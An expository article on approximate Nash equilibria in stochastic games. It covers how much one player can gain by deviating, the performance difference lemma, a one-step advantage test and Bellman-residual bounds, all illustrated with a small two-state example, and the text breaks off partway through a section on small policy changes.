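# Approximate Nash equilibria in stochastic games: bounding what one player gains by deviating

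## Stochastic games, best responses and the gain from deviating

A stochastic game is played in rounds, each of which starts in one of a set of states. In each round, all players see the current state and choose actions simultaneously. The state and their joint action determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model. *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964) illustrated it with firms competing for a market, where decisions in one period bring a profit or loss and also change the terms of competition in the next. Computer scientists often call a stochastic game a Markov game. It is the usual model for multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment.

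A Nash equilibrium of such a game is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Algorithms and training runs seldom find an exact equilibrium and usually produce policies that only approximate one. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect no fast general method even for approximate equilibria. The natural measure of the approximation is the most that any one player could gain by deviating while the others keep their policies. Without an upper bound on this gain, calling the policies an approximate equilibrium does not guarantee that the players have little to gain by deviating.

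### The model and a small example

The setup follows *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021). There are $n$ players, a finite set of states, and a finite set of actions for each player. When the players take the joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ in state $s$, player $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The starting state is drawn from a distribution $\mu$. A reward received $t$ rounds from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma\in[0,1)$ is the discount factor.

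A policy $\pi_i$ gives player $i$'s action probabilities in each state. It is stationary if those probabilities depend on the current state alone, whatever the round number and whatever happened before. A joint policy $\pi$ is one stationary policy for each player, and the players draw their actions independently, so that $\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid s)$. Player $i$'s value from state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

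$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ \pi\Big],$$

and the value from the starting distribution, $V_i^\pi(\mu)$, is the average of this over starting states. Since rewards are at most 1 and $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. That ceiling also goes by the name of effective horizon, because it is roughly the number of rounds that matter. It is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$.

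Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021) point out in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* that a stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent planning under uncertainty, and that a stochastic game with one state is a matrix game repeated forever. They add that the model also covers games of fixed length if the state includes the round number and play moves to a state with zero rewards after the last round.

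A game with two players and two states is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong. Call it the stay-or-go game. The discount factor is 0.9 and play starts in state $s_0$, where only player 1 has a choice:

- Stay earns player 1 a reward of 0.5 and leaves the game in $s_0$.
- Go earns player 1 nothing and moves the game to $s_1$ for ever.

Player 2 earns nothing in $s_0$. In $s_1$ only player 2 has a choice, and each round it chooses either Share or Keep. Share gives player 1 a reward of 1 and player 2 nothing, and Keep does the reverse. Let $q$ be the probability that player 2 chooses Share.

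Staying forever is worth $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$ to player 1. Once in $s_1$, player 1 receives $q$ per round on average, which is worth $10q$ from then on. Player 1 receives nothing in the round spent moving there, so going is worth $0.9\times 10q=9q$. Being in $s_1$ is worth $10(1-q)$ to player 2.

### Best responses

Suppose every player except $i$ has settled on a stationary policy, and write $\pi_{-i}$ for those policies together. From player $i$'s side the other players are now part of the environment. Averaging over their actions gives a reward and a set of transition odds that depend only on the state and on player $i$'s own action:

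$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

$$\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

These two define a single-player Markov decision process, player $i$'s induced decision problem. (*Gradient play in stochastic games* calls it the "averaged" MDP.) It applies only while the other players keep their policies fixed, because player $i$ faces a different problem if they change them.

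A best response is a policy with the highest value in the induced decision problem. Write $V_i^{\dagger}(s)$ for that highest value. It solves the Bellman equation

$$V_i^{\dagger}(s)=\max_{a_i}\Big[\bar r_i(s,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)\,V_i^{\dagger}(s')\Big],$$

which says that the best one can do from $s$ is the best combination of a reward now and a discounted best continuation. In the stay-or-go game player 1's best-response value from $s_0$ is $\max(5,\,9q)$, so Go is the better choice once $q$ exceeds 5/9.

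The maximum in that equation ranges over single actions. A player could also use a deviation that depends on history, such as staying for ten rounds and then going, or reacting to something player 2 did earlier. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) note in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that, against stationary opponents, some stationary, deterministic policy does at least as well as any history-dependent one.

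The right-hand side of the Bellman equation is a contraction, meaning that if two guesses at the values differ by at most $\delta$ in every state, it maps them to new guesses that differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. The equation therefore has exactly one solution. Picking a maximising action in each state gives a deterministic stationary policy that attains $V_i^\dagger$ from every state. Under any other policy, even one that depends on the history, the expected reward in each round plus $\gamma$ times the expected $V_i^\dagger$ of the next state is at most $V_i^\dagger$ of the current state, because that value is the maximum of this sum over actions. Discounting these inequalities and adding them over all rounds cancels the intermediate terms and shows that the total expected discounted reward is at most $V_i^\dagger$ of the starting state.

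We can check this by hand in the stay-or-go game. Staying for $k$ rounds and then going is worth $5(1-0.9^k)+0.9^k\cdot 9q$. This is a weighted average of the values of the two stationary options, so it is never more than the larger of them. If player 2 always shares, staying for ten rounds and then going is worth about 6.4, while going at once is worth 9.

The result depends on the opponents playing stationary policies. If an opponent plays tit-for-tat, copying the other side's last move, that move affects the future, and a policy that ignores it may do badly. The argument would apply again only if the last move were made part of the state. Restricting attention to stationary joint policies therefore leaves out equilibria that rest on tit-for-tat and similar punishments, as Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge. For a stationary joint policy, however, a bound on the gain from stationary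 deviations also bounds the gain from all deviations.

### The Nash gap

Player $i$'s deviation gain from state $s$ is the best-response value minus the current value,

$$g_i(\pi;s)=V_i^{\dagger}(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s),$$

and $g_i(\pi;\mu)$ is its average over starting states. It is never negative, because carrying on as before is always one of the options. The Nash gap is the largest deviation gain of any player:

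$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_i\; g_i(\pi;\mu).$$

A joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium if its Nash gap is at most ε, and an exact Nash equilibrium if the gap is zero. Many authors call the gap "exploitability", but some of them sum or average the players' gains instead of taking the largest. With $n$ players the sum can be up to $n$ times the maximum, so it is important to check which definition a reported figure uses.

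If player 1 always stays, the current value is 5 and the best-response value is $\max(5,9q)$, so player 1's deviation gain is $\max(0,\,9q-5)$. Starting from $s_0$, player 2 cannot gain by deviating, because play never reaches $s_1$ and player 2's strategy there has no effect. Stay with $q=0.6$ is therefore a 0.4-Nash equilibrium, and Stay with Keep ($q=0$) is an exact one.

The gap measures temptation, one player at a time, and says nothing about whether the players are doing well. Under Stay with Keep, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 0. If player 1 went and player 2 shared with probability 0.6, they would get 5.4 and 3.6, and both would be better off. But then player 2 could switch to Keep and collect 9, a gain of 5.4, so the Nash gap of the arrangement that both prefer is 5.4. (Whether a joint policy with a small gap lies near an exact equilibrium is a separate question again.)

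### A small gain from the start, or from every state

The definition above measures gains from the starting distribution. A stricter one requires that no player can gain more than ε from any state at all:

$$\max_{i,\,s}\; g_i(\pi;s)\le\varepsilon .$$

A joint policy that meets this condition is an ε-approximate Markov perfect equilibrium. The stay-or-go game separates the two definitions completely. From $s_0$ player 2 gains nothing by deviating, but from $s_1$ player 2 currently gets $10(1-q)$ and could get 10, a gain of $10q$. When player 1 always stays, the gains are:

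| Probability of Share, $q$ | Player 1's gain from $s_0$ | Player 2's gain from $s_0$ | Player 2's gain from $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The profile in the $q=0.5$ row is an exact Nash equilibrium from the start state $s_0$, but the largest gain from deviating across all states is 5, half the range of values. Stay is an exact equilibrium from $s_0$ with any $q$ up to 5/9, while an exact equilibrium from every state requires $q=0$.

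How far the two can drift apart depends on how soon play reaches the neglected state. A player can always follow the current policy until play first arrives at $s$ and respond optimally from then on. If $h(s)$ is the expected value of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the round of that first arrival (and $\gamma^T$ counts as zero if play never gets there), this deviation gains $h(s)\,g_i(\pi;s)$ from the start. The best response gains at least as much, so

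$$g_i(\pi;s)\le \frac{g_i(\pi;\mu)}{h(s)}.$$

If player 1 goes at once, $h(s_1)=0.9$ and the two measures are nearly equal for player 2. If player 1 goes with probability 0.01 in each round, $h(s_1)$ falls to about 0.083, and a player 2 who always shares has a gain of 0.83 from the start but 10 from $s_1$. If player 1 never goes, $h(s_1)$ is zero and the inequality gives no information. *Gradient play in stochastic games* avoids this case by assuming that every joint policy visits every state with positive probability. Under that assumption, the two definitions have the same exact equilibria, but a policy with a small positive gap from the start can still have a much larger one from a state that play rarely reaches.

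The terminology is not settled. Daskalakis and colleagues call the version from the starting distribution "ε-stationary" and the every-state version "ε-perfect". *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses "non-perfect" and "perfect", respectively. Both papers make the distinction for coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal may coordinate the players' actions. Nash equilibria are the case where the players randomize independently. Deng and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues use the every-state version throughout.

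The right version depends on the use. If the game does start from $\mu$ and no player makes a mistake, the gain from the start is the most a player can get by deviating. The stricter version is useful when play might reach an unplanned state, through a mistake or a change of starting point. It also rules out equilibria that rely on threats a player would not want to carry out when the time came, which Deng and colleagues give as a main reason for caring about it.

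### When equilibria exist

Shapley proved in 1953 that two-player zero-sum stochastic games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, have an equilibrium in stationary policies. Fink extended this to any finite number of players with arbitrary rewards, if the states and actions are finite. His equilibria hold from every state, and by the argument about memory, no player can gain by deviating to a history-dependent policy.

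Fink's proof uses costs instead of rewards and allows each player a separate discount factor. He fixes everyone's policies and shows by a contraction argument that each player has a unique best-response value in every state. He then maps each joint policy to the set of joint policies that are best responses to it. That set is closed and convex, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some joint policy belongs to its own set of best responses and is therefore an equilibrium. The theorem does not provide a method for finding it. There can also be more than one equilibrium. In a zero-sum game all equilibria give the players the same values, but in general, as Subramanian and colleagues stress, their values can differ.

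Fink remarked that his argument still works for countably many states if costs are bounded. For a continuum of states, the existence of a stationary equilibrium remained an open question for decades, and at least one published existence proof was flawed. Levy's *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (2013) settled part of the question with a counterexample that has finitely many players and actions and deterministic transitions. For small enough ε, this game doesn't even have a stationary ε-equilibrium.

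In outline, each state of Levy's game includes an infinite string of signs, the players take turns, and each move that does not end the game deletes the first sign. That sign determines whether the current player wants to match or mismatch what the next player will do. Two states, one starting with each sign, lead to the same next state. The current player has a strict preference in at least one of the two, whatever the next player plans to do in that next state. Levy showed that no stationary policies regular enough to have well-defined expected values can satisfy all of these preferences at once, even approximately.

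His second counterexample concerned games with more noise in the transitions, where the distributions of the next state all have densities with respect to one fixed measure. Andrew McLennan found an error in it. Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"*, replaced it with a new game, due to Levy, that has no exact stationary equilibrium for any positive discount factor. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022), in *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, proved that such games still have a stationary ε-equilibrium for every ε above zero, provided that costs and transition densities vary continuously with the players' actions. Their proof does not need a condition on the densities that an earlier theorem required. So in some games, stationary policies can bring the gap as close to zero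 as one likes but never to zero. Finite games always have an exact stationary equilibrium, so the only reason to accept an approximate one is computational.

### How large is ε?

A deviation gain is a sum over an infinite stream of rewards, so its size means little without knowing γ. Values range from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so an ε of 1 is half the range at $\gamma=0.5$, a tenth at $\gamma=0.9$ and a hundredth at $\gamma=0.99$. Once ε reaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, every joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium, so an upper bound on the gap that exceeds this value is useless even if it is correct.

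Converting a gain to a rate per round often helps. An extra reward of $c$ in every round adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to a player's value, so a gain of $\varepsilon$ is equivalent to an extra reward of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ per round. When $q=0.6$, player 1 forgoes 0.4 in total by staying, or 0.04 per round, while receiving 0.5 per round.

Many papers build this conversion in by multiplying all values by $1-\gamma$. Subramanian and colleagues describe this as the standard convention in game theory, though part of the AI literature leaves it out. An ε normalized this way has to be scaled up before it can be compared with a gap in plain sums. Farina and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, so we divide their ε by $1-\gamma$. Daskalakis and colleagues use rewards between −1 and 1, which doubles every gain, so we divide theirs by $2(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, an ε of 0.01 becomes 1 in the first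 case and 0.5 in the second.

The choice of unit matters when γ is close to 1. In plain sums, a gap of at most 1 means that no player gives up more than the equivalent of one full reward in the first round, however long the horizon. In scaled units, a fixed ε allows larger losses as the horizon grows. At $\gamma=0.999$, a scaled ε of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of 10 in plain sums, so a player could give up the entire reward of the first ten rounds and still be within ε.

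## An exact formula for one player's gain, and a one-step test

A deviation changes a player's actions and, through them, the states the player later visits. Subtracting the discounted sum of rewards without the deviation from the sum with it mixes these two effects. The performance difference lemma separates them by writing the gain as a sum of one-step gains, each measured against the current policy. The usual source is Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), on single-agent learning. The lemma applies directly to a player's induced decision problem.

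### The advantage of one action

Suppose player $i$ takes action $a_i$ once in state $s$ and then returns to the current policy, while everyone else carries on as before. The advantage of the action is the expected total from doing this, minus the current value of the state:

$$\bar A_i^\pi(s,a_i)=\bar r_i(s,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)\,V_i^\pi(s')-V_i^\pi(s).$$

The bars again stand for averages over the other players' actions. We average because players move simultaneously, so a player cannot see the others' actions before choosing. In matching pennies against an opponent who flips a fair coin, Heads wins against one outcome and loses against the other, so its average advantage is zero.

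If we also average over player $i$'s own current action probabilities, the first two terms add up to $V_i^\pi(s)$, so the mean advantage of the current policy is zero in every state. Therefore, if a player sometimes takes an action with a negative advantage, another action in the same state has a positive advantage.

In the stay-or-go game, let player 1 always stay and player 2 always share ($q=1$). Player 1's current values are 5 in $s_0$ and 10 in $s_1$. Going from $s_0$ earns nothing now and leads to $s_1$, so its advantage is $0+0.9\times10-5=4$. Staying has an advantage of $0.5+0.9\times5-5=0$.

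### Adding up the advantages

Now let player $i$ switch to some other policy $\pi_i'$ for good. Write $s_t$ and $a_{i,t}$ for the states and actions that result, and $r_t$ for player $i$'s rewards. By the definition of the advantage, $\bar A_i^\pi(s_t,a_{i,t})$ is the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V_i^\pi(s_{t+1})-V_i^\pi(s_t)$, given the play so far and the action just chosen. Multiply this quantity by $\gamma^t$ and add over the first $T$ rounds. Each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends:

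$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma V_i^\pi(s_{t+1})-V_i^\pi(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^T V_i^\pi(s_T)-V_i^\pi(s_0).$$

As $T$ grows, the term $\gamma^T V_i^\pi(s_T)$ goes to zero, because values never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. What remains is the total reward from the deviation minus the current value of the starting state. Taking expectations gives

$$V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(\mu)-V_i^{\pi}(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\bar A_i^\pi(s_t,a_{i,t})\Big].$$

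Nothing in this argument requires $\pi_i'$ to be stationary, so the identity also holds for deviations that depend on the history.

For a stationary deviation we can group the terms by state. Let $d'(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s)$ be the deviation's visitation distribution, the discounted share of time that play spends in $s$ after player $i$ has switched. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Then

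$$V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(\mu)-V_i^{\pi}(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d'(s)\sum_{a_i}\pi_i'(a_i\mid s)\,\bar A_i^\pi(s,a_i).$$

This is the performance difference lemma for one player. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) states it with action values in place of advantages and $\pi_i'-\pi_i$ in place of $\pi_i'$. The two forms agree because the current policy's mean advantage is zero in each state, and subtracting the same number from every action value in a state doesn't change the sum weighted by $\pi_i'-\pi_i$.

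If player 1 goes at once in the stay-or-go game, play is in $s_0$ only for the first round, which is 0.1 of discounted time. The gain is therefore $10\times0.1\times4=4$, which matches the direct calculation, $9-5=4$.

The weights in the formula come from the deviation's visits. Under the current policy play spends all its time in $s_0$, and using that share would have given $10\times1\times4=40$. The mistake can also hide a gain. Suppose player 1 made the choice in $s_1$ as well, and currently plans to stay and, if play ever reached $s_1$, to choose Keep. Going then has an advantage of $-5$, since $s_1$ pays player 1 nothing under this plan. Choosing Share in $s_1$ has an advantage of 1. Current play never leaves $s_0$, where no action has a positive advantage, so weighting by current visits would suggest that no deviation gains anything. In fact going and then sharing earns 9 instead of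 5, and the lemma gives the right answer:

$$10\times\big(0.1\times(-5)+0.9\times1\big)=4.$$

In the original game, two players would have to change their policies to make this switch, which is why Stay with Keep is an equilibrium there. The Nash gap considers changes to only one player's policy, but *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Barakat and He, 2024) uses a version of the lemma in which every player's policy changes at once, to analyze algorithms that update all players simultaneously.

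### The one-step test

Let $\delta$ be the largest advantage that any action of player $i$ has in any state. Every term in the sum of discounted advantages is then at most $\gamma^t\delta$, and adding them up gives

$$g_i(\pi;s)\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

So if no single action, taken once, improves on the current policy by more than $\delta$, no deviation of any kind gains more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With the largest $\delta$ over all players, this expression bounds the Nash gap from every state, and hence from any starting distribution. In the per-round units of the previous section, the bound is $\delta$.

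The test doesn't require solving for a best response. It requires only computing the current policy's values, by solving a linear system with one equation per state, and checking each player's actions in every state, including states that current play never reaches. In the example where player 1 controls both states, checking only $s_0$ would give $\delta=0$ and miss a gain of 4.

No smaller multiple of $\delta$ would work in general. Take a game with one state and a player who can earn 0 or 1 each round, and who currently always earns 0. The current value is 0, so the better action has an advantage of 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ the test gives a bound of 10, and switching for good gains exactly 10. The stay-or-go game contains this case, since player 2 can choose Keep over and over again in $s_1$. Player 1 can use the advantage of Go only once. With player 1 always staying, the test gives:

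| Player and starting state | $q$ | Largest advantage, $\delta$ | Bound, $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from $s_0$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Player 1 from $s_0$ | 1 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Player 2 from $s_1$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| Player 2 from $s_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The bound of 40 is useless because no value in this game exceeds 10. An advantage can itself be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the test can return a bound as large as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 here.

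There are two places where the test can lose accuracy. Alatur and colleagues pass through an intermediate bound in one of their proofs, which takes the best advantage in each state but keeps the deviation's visits as weights:

$$V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(\mu)-V_i^\pi(\mu)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d'(s)\max_{a_i}\bar A_i^\pi(s,a_i).$$

The first step is exact for player 1 at $q=1$, so all of the slack comes from the next step, which replaces the weighted average over states with the worst state. When player 1 controls both states, the first step also loses accuracy. The best response must have an advantage of $-5$ in $s_0$ to reach $s_1$, but the intermediate bound uses 0 there, so it comes to 9 instead of 4.

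The intermediate bound is harder to use because its weights depend on a deviation that we don't yet know, but the structure of the game sometimes helps. If player $i$ can take actions with a positive advantage in at most $k$ rounds, however they play, then at most $k$ terms of the sum can be positive and the gain is at most $\delta(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. Player 1 can delay and revisit $s_0$ any number of times, but only going has a positive advantage there, and it leaves $s_0$ for good. So $k=1$, and the bound is 4.

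### The converse, and one-shot deviations

A policy can fail the test badly and still have a small gap, as player 1's policy does. But if no deviation gains more than ε from any state, then no action in any state has an advantage above ε.

To prove it, pick any state $s$ and action $a_i$, start the game in $s$, and let player $i$ take $a_i$ in the first round and follow the current policy afterwards. By definition this gains exactly $\bar A_i^\pi(s,a_i)$. It is not a stationary deviation, but the best stationary response does at least as well as any history-dependent one, so the advantage is at most $g_i(\pi;s)\le\varepsilon$. Combining this with the test gives

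$$\max_{s,a_i}\bar A_i^\pi(s,a_i)\;\le\;\max_s g_i(\pi;s)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a_i}\bar A_i^\pi(s,a_i).$$

The largest advantage therefore determines the every-state gain to within a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Conversely, a small gain guarantees small advantages only if the gain is small from every state. For example, with $q=0.5$ and player 1 staying, neither player can gain anything from $s_0$, but Keep has an advantage of 0.5 in $s_1$.

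Suppose player $i$ switches permanently to $a_i$ in state $s$ and changes nothing elsewhere. By the lemma, the gain starting from $s$ is the advantage multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ under the new policy. That number is at least 1, because play starts in $s$, and at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. It is 1 for player 1's switch to Go and 10 for player 2's switch to Keep.

*The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) proves a related property. When a player gradually changes policy in only one state, the player's value moves in one direction, and its slope stays between upper and lower bounds. The paper uses this to give a simpler proof that stationary equilibria exist. The property does not extend to changes in several states at once. In the example where player 1 controls both states, going without sharing loses 5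 and sharing without going gains nothing from $s_0$, but doing both gains 4.

When $\delta=0$, the test becomes the one-shot deviation principle: if no player can profit from changing a single action, in any state, and then returning to the policy, no player can profit from any deviation. When $\delta>0$, the test is an approximate version of this principle, and the bound on the gain from any deviation is $\delta$ multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows that at a strict equilibrium, where every deviation makes the deviating player worse off, each player has one action in every state with an advantage of zero, and all other actions have negative advantages. This again assumes that every joint policy visits every state.

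Some learning algorithms approximately perform this test as they run. In projected Q-ascent, each player adds the actions' averaged values, multiplied by a step size $\eta$, to its action probabilities in each state, and then projects the result onto valid probabilities. Alatur and colleagues show that, for small enough $\eta$, if an update moves a player's probabilities in a state by a Euclidean distance $m$, no other choice of action probabilities there has an expected advantage above $3m/\eta$. If $m$ is the largest such distance across all players and states, the Nash gap before the update is therefore at most $3m/(\eta(1-\gamma))$.

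This is useful in Markov potential games, where a single function changes by exactly as much as a player's value when that player alone deviates. With a suitable step size, each update increases this function. Since the function is bounded, the updates cannot stay large forever. Ding and colleagues proved that the algorithm reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium of such a game in a number of iterations that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Outside this class, the players may keep changing their policies indefinitely, and the bound may never become small.

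### Bellman residuals

So far we have assumed that the current policy's values are known exactly. The same idea works with an arbitrary guess $v_i$ at player $i$'s values. Let $T_i^{*}v_i$ be the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for best responses, with $v_i$ in place of $V_i^\dagger$. Let $T_i^{\pi}v_i$ be the same expression with the maximum replaced by an average weighted by player $i$'s current action probabilities.

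The differences $T_i^*v_i-v_i$ and $T_i^\pi v_i-v_i$ are Bellman residuals. If the guess $v_i$ equals the current value, the second residual is zero and the first is the largest advantage in each state, so the one-step test bounds the first residual.

Suppose that in every state the first residual is at most $\delta_1$ in absolute value and the second is at most $\delta_2$. Let $D$ be the largest absolute difference, over all states, between $v_i$ and the best-response value. Applying $T_i^*$ multiplies the largest difference between two value functions by at most $\gamma$ and leaves the best-response value unchanged, so $D\le\gamma D+\delta_1$, which gives $D\le\delta_1/(1-\gamma)$. By the same reasoning, $v_i$ is within $\delta_2/(1-\gamma)$ of the current value. The deviation gain is the best-response value minus the current value, so it is at most $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/(1-\gamma)$.

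Pérolat, Strub and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data*, turned this into a method for learning approximate equilibria from recorded play. The largest residual over all states is hard to estimate from samples, so they work with averages. Their theorem covers a family of norms. With plain averages it reads

$$\sum_i\rho(i)\sum_s\mu(s)\,g_i(\pi;s)\le\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\sum_i\rho(i)\sum_s\nu(s)\Big(|T_i^*v_i(s)-v_i(s)|+|T_i^\pi v_i(s)-v_i(s)|\Big).$$

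Here $\rho$ gives the weights on the players, $\mu$ the distribution of starting states, and $\nu$ the weights on the states where the residuals are measured. The constant $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and joint policies, of the share of time that play from $\mu$ spends in a state to that state's weight in $\nu$. The bound includes $C$ because a deviation may lead play to states that have little weight in $\nu$. If $\nu$ gives every state the same weight, $C$ is at most the number of states. For player 1 in the stay-or-go game at $q=1$, equal weights give an average residual of 2 and $C=2$, so the bound is again 40.

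Pérolat and colleagues call a joint policy with a small average gain a "weak" ε-Nash equilibrium. The average can be small even when the gain is large for one player or in one state. With $n$ equally weighted players, an average of ε guarantees only that each player's gain from state $s$ is at most $n\varepsilon/\mu(s)$.

The method searches jointly for values and policies that make the right-hand side small. If both residuals are zero in every state for every player, the joint policy is an exact equilibrium, but the search is a non-convex optimisation problem and may end before the residuals reach zero. Pérolat and colleagues represented the values and policies with neural networks, and learned equilibria in randomly generated games where players take turns.

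They had to search over policies as well because values alone do not determine an equilibrium in general. If the values that players expect from the next round on are fixed, each state becomes a matrix game with payoffs $r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_i^\pi(s')$. A joint policy passes the one-step test with $\delta$ exactly when its action probabilities form a δ-Nash equilibrium of the matrix game in every state. In two-player zero-sum games, one can find an equilibrium by repeatedly solving these matrix games and updating the values. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, built a learning algorithm on this method in which each player sees only the state and its own payoffs. With added exploration, the number of samples it needs grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-8}$. With general rewards, a matrix game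 can have several equilibria with different values, and Pérolat and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm relying on value functions alone can find a stationary equilibrium in every game.

### Without discounting

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the sum of the discount weights over all rounds. In an undiscounted game of $H$ rounds, the total weight is $H$. The gain is then the sum of $H$ expected advantages, a formula that the course notes *Performance Difference Lemma* leave as an exercise. The gain is therefore at most $H\delta$. If the game has neither discounting nor a fixed end, the total weight is not finite, and a small $\delta$ alone does not bound the gain.

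A game with one active state shows this. Each round, a player chooses Left or Right. The game then ends with probability $p$, with payoff 0 after Left and 1 after Right, and otherwise continues with no payoff. A player who flips a fair coin each round has an expected payoff of $1/2$. Choosing Right in the first round and then returning to the coin adds only $p/2$, which can be as small as we like. Always choosing Right raises the expected payoff to 1, a gain of $1/2$ however small $p$ is.

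Simon (2011), in *A Proof of the Vieille result using a kind of discount factor*, found a one-step condition that does work for undiscounted games of this kind, but it requires the players to monitor each other. He studied two-player positive recursive games, in which payoffs come only when play reaches a state it can never leave, and one of the players receives a positive payoff in every such state. He showed that for an ε-equilibrium to exist it is enough that the players follow fixed action probabilities on a finite set of $n$ states and that a one-stage deviation gains at most

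$$\frac{\varepsilon^3}{nM}.$$

Here $M$ bounds the difference between any two payoffs, and $n$ is the number of states on which the players' behaviour depends. There may be more of these than the original game has. Simon's construction, for example, splits some of the original states into two or three according to what has happened earlier. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $n=10$ and $M=1$, the allowed one-step gain is 0.0001.

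The coin-flipping player satisfies this condition when $p$ is small, yet has a profitable deviation. In Simon's equilibrium, the threat of punishment prevents this deviation. Each player keeps a running total of the other's one-step gains and losses, and starts to punish if the total exceeds ε or the other player uses an action outside the agreed policy. The telescoping argument still applies up to that point, so a player who always picks the better action gains little more than ε before the punishment begins. To deter deviation, the punishment must hold the deviating player to roughly the payoff that the agreed policies provide, which Simon includes as a separate condition. His detailed result gives a $4\varepsilon$-equilibrium for these monitored strategies, but it does not bound the gain from deviating when the other player follows the stationary policy without monitoring and punishment.

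The $n$, the $M$ and the cube all come from having to avoid punishing honest players. An honest player's random choices also produce gains and losses, and the running total might pass $\varepsilon$ by chance. Suppose that after each visit to a state, play leaves it for good with probability $a$. Simon shows that the average size of the change in value at each visit is then at most $aM$. The expected number of visits is $1/a$, so each state contributes at most $M$ to the expected total movement, and all $n$ states together contribute at most $nM$. Since no single gain or loss exceeds $\delta$, the expected sum of their squares is at most $\delta nM$. By Doob's inequality, a standard bound on running totals in fair games, the probability that the total ever exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta nM/\varepsilon^2$. This is at most $\varepsilon$ when $\delta\le\varepsilon^3/(nM)$.

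Simon uses a random walk to show that the number of states cannot simply be dropped from the condition. A player moves left or right with equal probability along positions $0,1,\dots,n$, and the game ends with a payoff of 0 at the left end and 1 at the right. Position $k$ is worth $k/n$, so each step changes the player's expected payoff by only $1/n$. But a walk that starts at a value of 0.5 has probability $5/6$ of reaching 0.6 before 0. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, an honest player would therefore face punishment five times out of six, however many positions there are.

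## How much a player can gain by changing policy slightly

The one-step test covers every deviation, however large, but learning algorithms mostly change a policy a little at a time. Researchers in single-agent reinforcement learning have worked out how much an agent can gain or lose from one small change. These results also apply to a player's induced decision problem, as Wen, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization*. Throughout this section, the other players keep their policies fixed.

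### Measures of closeness

Kakade and Langford analyze mixtures of two policies. In each round the player follows a target policy $\tau_i$ with probability $\alpha$ and the current policy $\pi_i$ otherwise, so the new policy is $\pi_i'=(1-\alpha)\pi_i+\alpha\tau_i$.

Total variation distance allows a change in any direction. In state $s$ it is

$$D(s)=\tfrac12\sum_{a_i}\big|\pi_i'(a_i\mid s)-\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\big|,$$

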